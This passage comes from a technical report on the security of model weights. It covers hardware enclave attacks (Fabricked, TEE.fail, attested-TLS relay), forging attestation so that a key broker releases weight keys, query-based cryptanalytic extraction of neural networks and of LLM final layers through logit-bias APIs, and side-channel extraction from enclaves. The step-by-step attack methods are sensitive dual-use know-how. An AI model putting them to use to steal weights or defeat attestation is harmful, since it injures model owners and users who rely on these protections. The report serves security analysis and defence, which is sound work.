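This is harmful because the device rules also affect the security processor's requests to main memory. Schlüter and colleagues found that the network looks for a matching device rule first when it receives such a request, so a malicious host can divert the security processor's writes.

The host diverts the writes that set up the table that lists permissions for each 4 KB page of memory. The hypervisor can write to this table until the security processor fills it with safe values. During the attack, those values go to an address that no device uses and are lost. Startup finishes normally, but the table still holds what the attacker put there, including permission to keep changing it. The hypervisor can then overwrite pages it should not be able to change.

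To forge a report, the host first starts the approved program and copies the encrypted fingerprint that the security processor stored for it. It then starts an altered program and writes the copy over the altered program's encrypted fingerprint. The key that encrypts these records stays the same until the machine restarts, so the copy still decrypts to the approved fingerprint. When the altered program requests a report, the security processor signs the false value with its genuine key, and this forgery succeeded every time.

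Schlüter and colleagues also read protected memory without forging anything. They let an honest virtual machine pass attestation, so a broker would have sent the key to the program the owner approved. They then switched on the machine's debug mode, in which the hypervisor can have the security processor decrypt memory. A single encrypted bit controls this mode. The attacker can't choose what the bit decrypts to, but each overwrite has a 50 percent chance of producing the right value, and the virtual machine can't detect failed attempts. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

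Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* gives the 100 percent success rate for the exploit as a whole, based on experiments with one Zen 5 processor on one motherboard. Schlüter and colleagues had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they did not try rented cloud machines, where providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could disable the server. Those restrictions would apply to a cloud customer but not to the provider. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Nobody has established whether Intel's processors have a similar flaw, because Intel doesn't document how they check memory routing. Google's Project Zero reviewed TDX against malicious boot firmware and found no weakness, though it complained about the missing documentation.

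AMD learned of the problem (CVE-2025-54510) in August 2025 and has patched it. The patch protects an owner only if the key broker rejects machines that lack it. The broker can check this because AMD derives the signing key from the firmware version and secrets in the chip (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*).

But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on an older AMD server line, EPYC Milan, that extracts the seed behind those signing keys. Someone with the seed should be able to calculate the key for a patched version and claim updates that the machine doesn't have. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way to misdirect the security processor, by changing the addresses of internal devices. Owners will probably have to require more patches after the one for Fabricked.

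### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

Even genuine attestation evidence is useless if it describes a machine other than the one the client is connected to. Some systems try to verify both the evidence and the connection by including attestation in the handshake of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that an attacker can obtain a valid report from a genuine enclave and relay it to a client, which then encrypts its data to the attacker's machine. Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols, to analyse seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and found that none of them prevented the relay.

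The flaw had been publicly listed in March as CVE-2026-33697, for a system called Cocos AI. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker must first extract the enclave's temporary TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel.

The party in danger is the client, who checks the attestation evidence and then sends something secret. With a hosted model, the client is normally the user, whose prompts would go to the wrong machine while the weights stayed in place. But when an owner uploads weights or a decryption key to an attested server, the owner is the client.

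The broker in the previous section encrypts the data key to a public key named in the signed report, so an attacker who only relays the report can't decrypt the data key. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends this "attest-then-provision" pattern and argues that the flaw leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the distinction is fair. However, if the stolen private key matches the public key in the report, the attacker can decrypt the data key too.

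Sardar and colleagues want developers to perform attestation after the handshake, and one affected company, Privasys, made that change in September 2026. Another system, Contrast, is open to relay attacks in versions before 1.16.0, according to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. This comparison is a poor guide for an owner of weights because TEE.fail has no score, and the vendors had already excluded attacks of its kind.

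### From a forged report to the weights

None of these researchers stole a model's weights. The conclusion that a forged report would give an attacker the weights is a short inference from the key-release procedure.

Suppose a thief has a copy of the encrypted weight file and can sign reports with a stolen Intel key. The thief generates a key pair and places the public key in a report that contains the approved program's fingerprints. If the broker asks for GPU evidence, the thief forwards it from another computer, as in the dstack experiment. A broker that relies on these checks alone will encrypt the data key to the thief's public key. The thief can then decrypt the file on an ordinary computer and obtain the exact weights.

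| | TEE.fail | Fabricked | Attested TLS relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs | An interposer and control of the operating system | Control of the hypervisor and boot firmware | The enclave's temporary TLS key |
| Researchers showed | Theft of an Intel key, forged CPU reports, use of another computer's GPU report | Forged reports and access to protected memory on Zen 5 | A client can accept evidence from a different machine |
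| Inferred result for weights | A deceived broker releases the data key | The same, or the host reads the weights from memory | The attacker receives what the owner sends |
| Remedy | No fix for current processors | Firmware update | Attestation after the handshake |

The closest demonstration involves a blockchain network called Secret, which keeps one master key in enclaves on all its validating machines. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to read one machine's private key from its enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key, all without forging an attestation. A data key that a broker has correctly released to a genuine enclave could be exposed in a similar way. It might be harder to read, because the attack depends on how a program uses its key, and decrypting a file involves different calculations from the ones they observed.

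### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, and both companies repeated it for DDRop. Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

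The companies had published this exclusion before the attacks, so they broke no promise. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use server enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, even though the enclaves rely on the operator for physical security. Daniel Genkin, one of the team, described the user's position as "We don't know where the hardware is" in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

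The vendors' reply is reasonable for attacks by outsiders on a rented data centre run by a large cloud company. These companies guard their buildings and supply chains well, and a hacker who takes over an administrator's account from abroad can't insert a circuit board. But the owner of the weights still has to trust the provider's technicians, and it is unclear whether a government could compel the provider to attack its own machines. The reply also doesn't cover Fabricked, which needs no physical access.

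Guarding a data centre does not protect the weights if the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor. A thief can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to request the weights of a model that runs in the guarded data centre. Intel suggests that platform owners identify their machines by their certificates, and Chuang and colleagues recommend that users verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors. With such a list, the broker would reject the thief's server, and the thief would need physical access to a listed machine.

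An owner that runs the model on its own site can easily draw up this list because it knows which processors it bought. It also chooses the guards and decides who may open a server. The vendors' reply is least harmful to this owner, since the enclave mainly has to stop remote hackers and employees with administrator accounts. Employees who are allowed to replace memory modules remain a problem, as do servers altered before delivery.

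The list doesn't help on a customer's premises, because the customer's processor has to be on it. The customer already has the access that TEE.fail requires, and the equipment costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a leading model. The vendors themselves say their enclaves don't cover this situation, so an owner who sends weights there should rely on the enclave only to stop people who reach the machine over the network.

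## Recovering weights from queries alone

TEE.fail and Fabricked both defeat the enclave, but an API user can recover some weights even if the enclave is secure. Four queries were enough to recover the linear model in the first section, but neural networks aren't linear. How much an API user can recover from a real network depends on the functions inside it and on how much of each answer the service returns. Through queries alone, researchers have recovered almost all the weights of some small ReLU networks and the last layer of commercial language models.

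### Finding a neuron by its corner

A neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes the sum through its activation function. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero, so the neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. An attacker who queries inputs along a straight line and plots the output therefore sees straight segments joined at corners. Each corner occurs at an input where some neuron's sum is zero.

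Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 5

The attacker knows the form of this network but none of its five numbers.

| Input | Answer | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | |
| (1, 0) | 5 | The slope along x₁ is 0 here |
| (3, 0) | 11 | |
| (4, 0) | 17 | The slope along x₁ is 6 here |
| (1, 1) | 5 | The slope along x₂ is 0 near (1, 0) |
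| (3, 1) | 8 | The slope along x₂ is −3 near (3, 0) |

The first two answers lie on a flat line and the next two on a line with slope 6. The lines meet at x₁ = 2, where the neuron switches on. Across this corner, the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by −3 along x₂. Each change is the neuron's weight for that input times 3, the factor that multiplies the neuron's output. The attacker doesn't know this factor, but it is the same for both inputs, so dividing one change by the other gives the ratio of the two weights, 1 to −0.5.

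If the weights are 1 and −0.5, the constant must be −2, because the sum is zero at the corner (2, 0). The output is flat where x₁ is less than 2, so the neuron must be off on that side. The attacker can now write down a copy:

g(x₁, x₂) = 6 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2) + 5

Both f and g give 11 for the input (4, 2), and they agree on every other input. They differ only by the undetectable rescaling described in the first section.

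A network with many neurons usually has a nonzero slope on both sides of a corner. Subtracting the slopes still isolates one neuron, because the neurons that don't switch there contribute equally to both sides and cancel out. But the attacker can no longer tell on which side the neuron is off, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by the straight line z and so have the same corner and the same change in slope. Each corner reveals a neuron's weights up to an unknown scale, which may be negative. Researchers call this partial result the neuron's signature and find the sign in a separate step.

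### From one hidden layer to eight

The method for recovering a whole network's weights comes from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the network as a cipher and its weights as the key. Cryptographers expect a cipher to protect its key even from someone who can encrypt any text they choose. Nobody designs neural networks to meet that standard, and the researchers argued that it would be surprising if networks met it by accident.

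The attacker picks random lines through the input space, finds corners along them by repeatedly halving intervals, and calculates a signature at each corner. A first-layer neuron gives the same signature at all its corners, while signatures from deeper neurons don't match, so the attacker keeps the ones that recur. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to the second layer. Deeper layers are harder because a neuron that is off outputs zero, and the attacker can't learn anything about a weight that is multiplied by zero. The attacker therefore has to combine partial signatures from several corners.

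The largest network in the 2020 experiments had 100,480 weights and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). It classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of test images. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on the same network but got some weights wrong by almost 0.3.

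The 2020 attacker knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, and received the complete output, which the network calculated with 64-bit precision. The three researchers thought later work could relax all of these conditions, and they called only the attack's reliance on ReLU fundamental.

An earlier method of finding signs generally took exponential time, so the work could double with each additional neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster method and reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, but that experiment started from correct signatures. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* later reported attempts to recover the signatures as well, which got no further than the third hidden layer.

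*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to two problems. Around a single corner deep in a network, too few of the earlier neurons vary, so the attacker's equations have many solutions and the program may choose a wrong one. Corners from later layers can also produce signatures that seem to belong to the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues combined more corners to fix the first problem and added checks to filter out the false signatures.

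They then attacked a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, trained on small colour photographs. After about 19.5 hours on a desktop processor, they had recovered 99.9 percent of the weights that affect the output. The copy was accurate to within 0.04 percent on 73 percent of inputs. The other inputs each depend on at least one missing weight, so the share of weights recovered is a poor guide to how well a copy works.

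With more queries, the attacker would find some of the missing weights, but not those that connect a neuron to an earlier one that is off at every corner where the connection could be measured. Width also limits the attack. With sixteen neurons per layer, it reached the seventh hidden layer, recovered 12 of the 16 signatures there with low precision, and could not continue.

### When the service returns only a label

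Many services return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", without a score, and researchers long treated this as a defence against exact extraction. But an attacker can find inputs where two labels tie by starting with one image of each kind and repeatedly halving the distance between them. These ties form a boundary made of flat pieces, which bends where a neuron switches on or off. The boundary's directions on either side of a bend give the attacker information about that neuron's weights.

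*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described the first attack of this kind, which needed exponential time to find the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to polynomial time in theory. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputed that claim because neurons that are on for nearly every input almost never produce a corner.

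*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Its method finds the neurons' signs by reusing directions the attacker has already measured. The older method takes many more queries because it follows the decision boundary away from a corner and measures how soon a later neuron switches. Given correct signatures and earlier layers, the new method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with layers of 128 neurons, while the older one found 337 from the same data.

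| Attack | Hidden layers | Answers seen | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 1 of 128 neurons | Full output | 3 million | Almost exact on all inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 neurons | Full output | 930 million | Accurate on 73 percent of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 of 16 neurons | Label | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5 percent of inputs |
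| Ito and colleagues | 6 of 16 neurons | Label | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9 percent of inputs |

The labels-only attack uses about 265,000 queries for each corner. To measure the boundary's direction, the attacker must locate it separately along each of the 784 input dimensions, on both sides of the corner. At 1,000 queries per second, the larger of the two attacks would take more than three years. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise rather than on pictures of digits, so the agreement rate on ordinary inputs could be higher or lower.

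Researchers have also extended these methods to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* still listed one common type, networks with max pooling, as an open problem for attackers who see only labels. A month later, Liu, Ma and colleagues cited an attack on that type in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. They also removed another of the 2020 conditions by showing that an attacker doesn't need to know the architecture of the convolutional layers. A filter uses one patch of the image at a time, so its signature is zero outside that patch, and the pattern of zeros reveals the filter's size and how far it moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested.

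So an enclave gives a small ReLU network little protection from an API user who can send unlimited queries. The host operator may need fewer queries if the machine also leaks information about the computation, as the next section describes. But a language model with 70 billion weights is about 700,000 times the size of the largest network in the 2020 experiments, and its computation is mostly smooth, without the corners these attacks look for.

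### The last layer of a language model

A language model's last step is a large multiplication that an attacker can analyse without finding any corners. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, whose length d is the model's width. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so produces one logit per token:

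z = Wh

With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the model calculates 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. Every list of logits the model can produce is a combination of the 4,096 columns of W, so they all lie in a 4,096-dimensional space.

The effect appears in a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2. If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), three prompts might produce the logits (2, 3, 5), (1, −4, −3) and (6, 1, 7). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so an observer can tell that two hidden numbers determine all three.

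For a real model, the attacker collects more answers than the model's width, say 5,000, and makes them the columns of a table with 100,000 rows. A singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns and gives each one a size. If the width is 4,096, 4,096 patterns have sizes clearly above zero and the rest are zero apart from rounding errors. The attacker finds the width by counting the patterns in the first group.

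From the same patterns, the attacker can also recover W up to a linear change, as the matrix WG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. No set of logits can identify G, because a model with final layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces the same logits: (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) applied this to commercial services. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to any token's logit to encourage or ban particular words. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five beside a reference token, then read the probabilities and subtract the bias. At four tokens per query, a complete list of 100,000 logits takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who wants only the width d needs the logits of slightly more than d tokens for each prompt.

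For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final weight matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), up to a linear transformation. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

Finlayson and colleagues independently developed a similar attack and published it the same year in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's width is about 4,096 and that the attack costs under $1,000. They also pointed out that customers can check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model, because each model's logits lie in a different space.

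A thief cannot run a model from its last layer alone. In a model with 70 billion weights, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer contains about 820 million weights, or 1.2 percent of the total. The width is still commercially sensitive, because it helps competitors estimate the size of the whole model.

### After the APIs changed

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias set by a user from affecting the probabilities it returned, so an attacker could no longer push chosen tokens into the top five and read their probabilities.

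Hiding the probabilities does not stop the attack if users can still add a bias to a token's logit. The attacker raises the bias on one token until the model outputs it instead of the token it would otherwise output. The smallest bias that does this equals the difference between the two logits. Binary search gains about one bit of precision per query, so twenty queries measure the difference to about one part in a million of the starting range. Carlini and colleagues described attacks of this type, which need more queries than reading the probabilities directly. To prevent these attacks, a provider has to restrict the bias as well.

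In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues went further in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Many language models rescale the hidden state just before the final layer so that it always lies on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and someone who can determine this ellipse narrows the matrix G to little more than an unknown rotation. They did this for small models but judged it infeasible for production models. For a width of 4,096, the ellipse has about 8.4 million unknowns.

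No published attack appears to have used queries alone to recover the layers before the last one in a production language model. The ReLU method doesn't transfer, since *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* calls a ReLU-like activation essential to it. Most large language models use smooth activation functions, and their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so the output isn't made of straight pieces. An API user also has to send tokens from a fixed list, so they can't change an input by a millionth to measure a slope. Nobody has proved that another method couldn't get around these obstacles.

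### Counting the bits

A simple count gives a minimum that every method must respect, including ones that nobody has invented. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each. That is 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits, so there are 2 to the power 5.6 × 10¹¹ possible models. An attacker who reads n tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive at most 100,000ⁿ different sequences of answers. To distinguish every possible model, the attacker needs at least as many sequences as there are models:

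n ≥ 5.6 × 10¹¹ / log₂(100,000) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹¹ / 16.6 ≈ 34 billion tokens

The prompts don't count towards the total because the attacker wrote them and learns nothing from them.

This result depends on several assumptions, the first being that the weights are incompressible, meaning that every setting of the bits is equally likely. Trained weights have some regularity, and rounding them to 4 bits often leaves a model working nearly as well. A thief who accepted the rounded weights would need only 17 billion tokens. Different weights can also compute the same function, for example when neurons are reordered, but this reduces the total by less than one percent.

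The bound also assumes that the attacker starts with no information about the weights. Many companies adapt a model that anyone can download instead of training their own. If the owner's changes consist of 100 million 16-bit numbers, only 1.6 × 10⁹ bits are secret, and the minimum falls to 96 million tokens.

The minimum of 34 billion tokens also assumes that the service returns only tokens. Suppose it instead returns all the logits, and the model has a width of 8,192 with 16 bits for each number in the hidden state. Once the attacker knows the final matrix, each answer can reveal up to 131,072 bits, and the minimum falls to about 4.3 million answers. Hiding the logits therefore raises the minimum by a factor of about 8,000.

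Real answers contain far less than 16.6 bits of new information per token, since an attacker can guess much of any ordinary sentence in advance. At 2 bits per token, the attacker would need 280 billion tokens. Existing attacks are also very inefficient. The smaller network that Ito and colleagues attacked has about 13,500 weights. At 64 bits per weight, the same calculation gives about 260,000 labels, but their attack used 5.3 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

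The bound does little to make extraction expensive. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the minimum of 34 billion tokens would cost $340,000, a small fraction of GPT-4's reported training cost. The inner layers are safe from API users today because no known method comes anywhere near that minimum. The minimum doesn't apply to an attacker who only wants to imitate the model.

### Restricting the answers

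Hiding the logits works well against final-layer extraction, which needs them or an indirect way to measure them. With small ReLU networks, it only makes the attacker send more queries. It also takes the probabilities away from developers who use them to judge how confident the model is, rank several answers or study its behaviour. A provider can keep some of these uses possible by returning the probabilities of the top few tokens and not letting users combine them with a logit bias, but any probabilities it returns still reveal something about the last layer.

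Rounding the outputs affects users less. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded each output to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This defeated the original 2020 attack and changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average. The attack failed because it compares inputs that are very close together, and rounding erases the tiny differences between their outputs.

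An attacker can respond by taking larger steps. In the one-neuron example, the attacker could query at equal distances on either side of the corner, add the two answers and subtract twice the answer at the corner. Along x₁, the result is 6 times the distance. At a distance of 10⁻¹⁰, the result is useless because it is about the size of the rounding unit, but at 0.01 it is 0.06, more than 100 million times the rounding unit. Noman and colleagues used longer steps to recover models despite the rounding. But a step must not reach another neuron's corner, so rounding should obstruct the attacker more in networks whose corners are close together.

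Coarser rounding of a model's output probabilities protects more but affects users more. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) tested a model-stealing attack on probabilities rounded to a few decimal places. For some types of model, rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack but left it far more effective than one that used only labels. For others, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to weaken it severely.

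Random noise on the answers has a similar effect on measurements of slopes, but an attacker can average it away. Averaging the answers to 10,000 repeats of a query reduces independent noise a hundredfold. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the answer for a given input. The attacker then has to average over nearby inputs or take longer steps. Noise large enough to resist both methods will sometimes change which answer ranks first, so honest users will get wrong answers in close cases.

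Other defences change the network. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes inserting small extra networks between the layers. Each one passes on its input with only a little added noise, but its ReLU functions add false corners that the attacker has to sort from the real ones. The service could also replace the extra networks between queries, so that neighbouring queries run on slightly different models. The extra networks add computation to every query and reduce accuracy somewhat. A fixed set of them might only delay the attacker, who could extract them along with the rest and still obtain a working copy, though the delay could be long because current attacks cope badly with depth.

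Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, defended networks during training by penalising differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons. The penalty was meant to make the paired neurons switch on and off together, so that their signatures would be harder to distinguish. Answering queries takes no extra computation, but training has to balance the penalty against accuracy. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

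Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that similar neurons often still switch separately. The old attack had failed at a later stage, when it grouped signatures from different corners. It assigned two signatures to the same neuron if enough of their weights matched, even when the others were quite different. Wu and colleagues instead compared all the weights and the constant together. On six protected networks, this raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0 to 100 percent. They did not report extracting the remaining layers, but the defence relied on stopping the attacker at the first layer.

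For language models, Carlini and colleagues suggested changes to the final layer. A provider could add extra dimensions to the hidden state, which takes little computation, so that a singular value decomposition gives a false width. It could also put a nonlinear function between two final layers so that the logits no longer lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but this may require retraining.

Limiting the number of queries affects every attack described here without changing the model's answers. An ordinary user of a digit classifier has no reason to send it 5 billion images. But a limit is much less useful against final-layer extraction, which cost less than $20 for the older OpenAI models and could look like normal use by a busy customer.

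## Queries combined with side channels from inside an enclave

An API user who sees only labels may need billions of queries to extract even a small network, because each label reveals little. A host operator who runs the same network in an enclave can send the same queries and also watch the enclave's side channels while it processes them. The operator can then learn something about the values inside the network from each query, even if the enclave returns no answer.

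### Watching an activation function

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked small networks running in Intel SGX. Their attacker controls the operating system but has no physical access to the machine. The attacker knows the program and the network's architecture and can send any numbers as inputs, but doesn't need to see the outputs.

The leak comes from the exponential function, eˣ, which many activation functions use. In SGX's standard library, this function stops after 17 processor instructions if x is above about 88.72, because the result is too large for a 32-bit number. It stops after 18 if x is below about −103.97, because the result is too close to zero. Between these thresholds, it does the full calculation, which takes longer.

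The host can count the instructions with SGX-Step, a tool that sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after every instruction. At each interruption, the host checks which 4 KB page of memory the enclave just used. The page's contents stay encrypted, but the host learns how many instructions ran on the page that holds the exponential function. From that count, it can tell whether each neuron's sum was above 88.72, below −103.97 or in between.

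### Three searches for one neuron

Take a neuron with two inputs and the secret values w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −0.5 and b = 0.72. It calculates:

exp(0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.72)

The attacker sets x₂ to 0 and tries 100 for x₁. The sum is 80.72, so the function runs in full. At 1,000 the sum is 800.72, and the function stops early. The behaviour must change somewhere between the two, so the attacker tries 550, then 325, and keeps halving the interval. Twenty steps locate the change to within a thousandth. The change happens at 110, where the sum must equal 88.72. The attacker now knows the sum at that input without having seen it, which gives an equation in the weights.

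| Search | Behaviour changes at | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁, with x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 110 | 110w₁ + b = 88.72 |
| Lower x₁, with x₂ = 0 | x₁ = −130.8625 | −130.8625w₁ + b = −103.97 |
| Lower x₂, with x₁ = 0 | x₂ = −176 | −176w₂ + b = 88.72 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 240.8625w₁ = 192.69, so w₁ is 0.8. The first equation then gives b = 0.72, and the third gives w₂ = −0.5.

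The attacker needs both thresholds. If every search ended at 88.72, the attacker couldn't distinguish the true weights from weights half as large with a constant of 44.72, because the neuron would cross 88.72 at the same inputs in both cases.

### The 11-input network

Spielman and colleagues' main target predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a constant, which makes 1,200 unknowns. Each unknown needs its own equation, and finding each equation takes a search of 20 queries. The attack therefore takes 24,000 queries, plus a few to find starting points. Spielman and colleagues recovered the whole layer this way with an average error below 1 percent.

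A few weights were far less accurate than the rest. After 20 steps the average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5, or 450 percent if both are on the same scale. After 25 steps the average fell to 0.0005 and the largest error to 0.26. The largest error levelled off at about 0.15 after 30 steps, perhaps because of rounding problems in neurons with very small weights. Solving three extra equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28 percent at 25 steps.

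Spielman and colleagues compare their 20 queries per weight with about 100 for the method that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. The comparison with later attacks is more revealing. The 2020 attack on ReLU networks averaged about 30 queries per weight, which is hardly more, but it needed the complete output at high precision. The labels-only attack by Ito and colleagues used about 390,000 queries per weight on the smaller of its two networks. The leak therefore saves the most when the service reveals the least. (The networks differ, and the SGX attack recovered only one layer.)

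The attack could probably be faster, because each run shows the state of all 100 neurons but the program uses only one at a time. A sample log records 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that rate, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours.

### Deeper layers

The first layer holds 54 percent of this network's weights. Spielman and colleagues did not attack its other two layers, but they tried to recover deeper layers in a smaller network. That network was trained to multiply two numbers, and its first two layers use the sigmoid function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The attack recovered the first layer, this time by exploiting branches in the machine-learning library's sigmoid code.

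To search the second layer, the attacker has to choose inputs that make the first layer output particular values. Since the first layer is now known, they can calculate these inputs by running it backwards. But a sigmoid neuron only outputs values between 0 and 1, so with four inputs and weights of ordinary size, a second-layer sum never gets near 88.72.

The exponential function has six more thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, which such a sum can reach. These are symmetrical around zero, so the attacker can't tell a positive sum from a negative one. For the first neuron in the second layer, Spielman and colleagues found 35 sets of inputs at which the behaviour changed. That would have been plenty to solve for five unknowns, but they could not do so without knowing the signs of the sums.

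They suggest, but did not test, putting the recovered layers into a new network, keeping them fixed and training the rest on the original's answers. This should help most with networks that have a large share of their weights in the early layers, as many image classifiers do.

### HyperTheft and repeated ciphertexts

Host operators can also learn from what the enclave writes to memory. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploits the deterministic memory encryption of AMD's SEV, which turns identical data at the same address into identical ciphertext. For each address, the attacker records 1 if two successive writes produce the same ciphertext and 0 if they don't.

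Activation functions create many exact repeats, which should otherwise be rare among numbers with many decimal places. For example, ReLU turns sums of −2, −7 and 3 into 0, 0 and 3. If the program writes these results to the same address in turn, the first two ciphertexts match and the third differs.

Such a record covers only some of the intermediate results, and the attacker doesn't know which calculation produced each one, so they can't solve for the weights. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second network that takes the record as its input and outputs a complete set of weights for a simpler model. They trained it on records from their own models until the simpler models it generated could do the same tasks as the models that produced the records. Training took about seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU, and an attacker can use the same trained network against many targets.

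The attacker needs to know what kind of input the target accepts, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. They need data of that general kind, but not examples of the diseases the target detects. They don't need to know the architecture or send any queries. They watch the target process one input if the task has two classes, and at least ten inputs, one from each class, if it has ten.

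| Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 90–95% | 86–89% | 50% |
| Small photographs, 2 classes | 90–95% | 78–82% | 50% |
| Larger photographs, 10 classes, one copy | 90–95% | 68–73% | 10% |
| The same, with 21 copies voting | 90–95% | 91–94% | 10% |

The original models in the table are all versions of ResNet, a common image classifier. The generated weights are imitations by the definitions used here, since their outputs often differ from the original's, although Yuan and colleagues call them functionally equivalent.

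Combining the side-channel leak with queries works better than using either alone. To reach 90 to 95 percent accuracy, an attacker who trained an imitation from scratch using only the target's labels needed at least 80 queries for every 100 examples in the target's training set. An attacker who started from HyperTheft's weights needed about 15.

The experiments leave some doubt about how well the attack would work on a real server. Yuan and colleagues simulated the recordings for every target except the transformers, because the tool for stepping through AMD enclaves did not work with the latest firmware. For the transformers, which classified images, the researchers recovered only the attention layers and assumed that the attacker already had the rest.

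The records also depend on the input. In the classification tests, the copy had to classify the same image that the target was processing, so some of its accuracy could come from leaked information about the image. Yuan and colleagues note, however, that the copies agreed with the targets slightly more often than they were right, which suggests that the copies also learned some of the targets' mistakes.

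HyperTheft relies on a hypervisor that can read an enclave's ciphertext. AMD has since made the attack harder with its Zen 5 processors, which can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. An interposer like the one in TEE.fail gets around this protection. The TEE.fail interposer captured only part of the memory traffic, but that might be enough, since Yuan and colleagues report that HyperTheft still works when the recording misses 63 of every 64 writes. They did not test it with an interposer, which would miss writes in a different pattern.

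### Architecture from the timing of instructions

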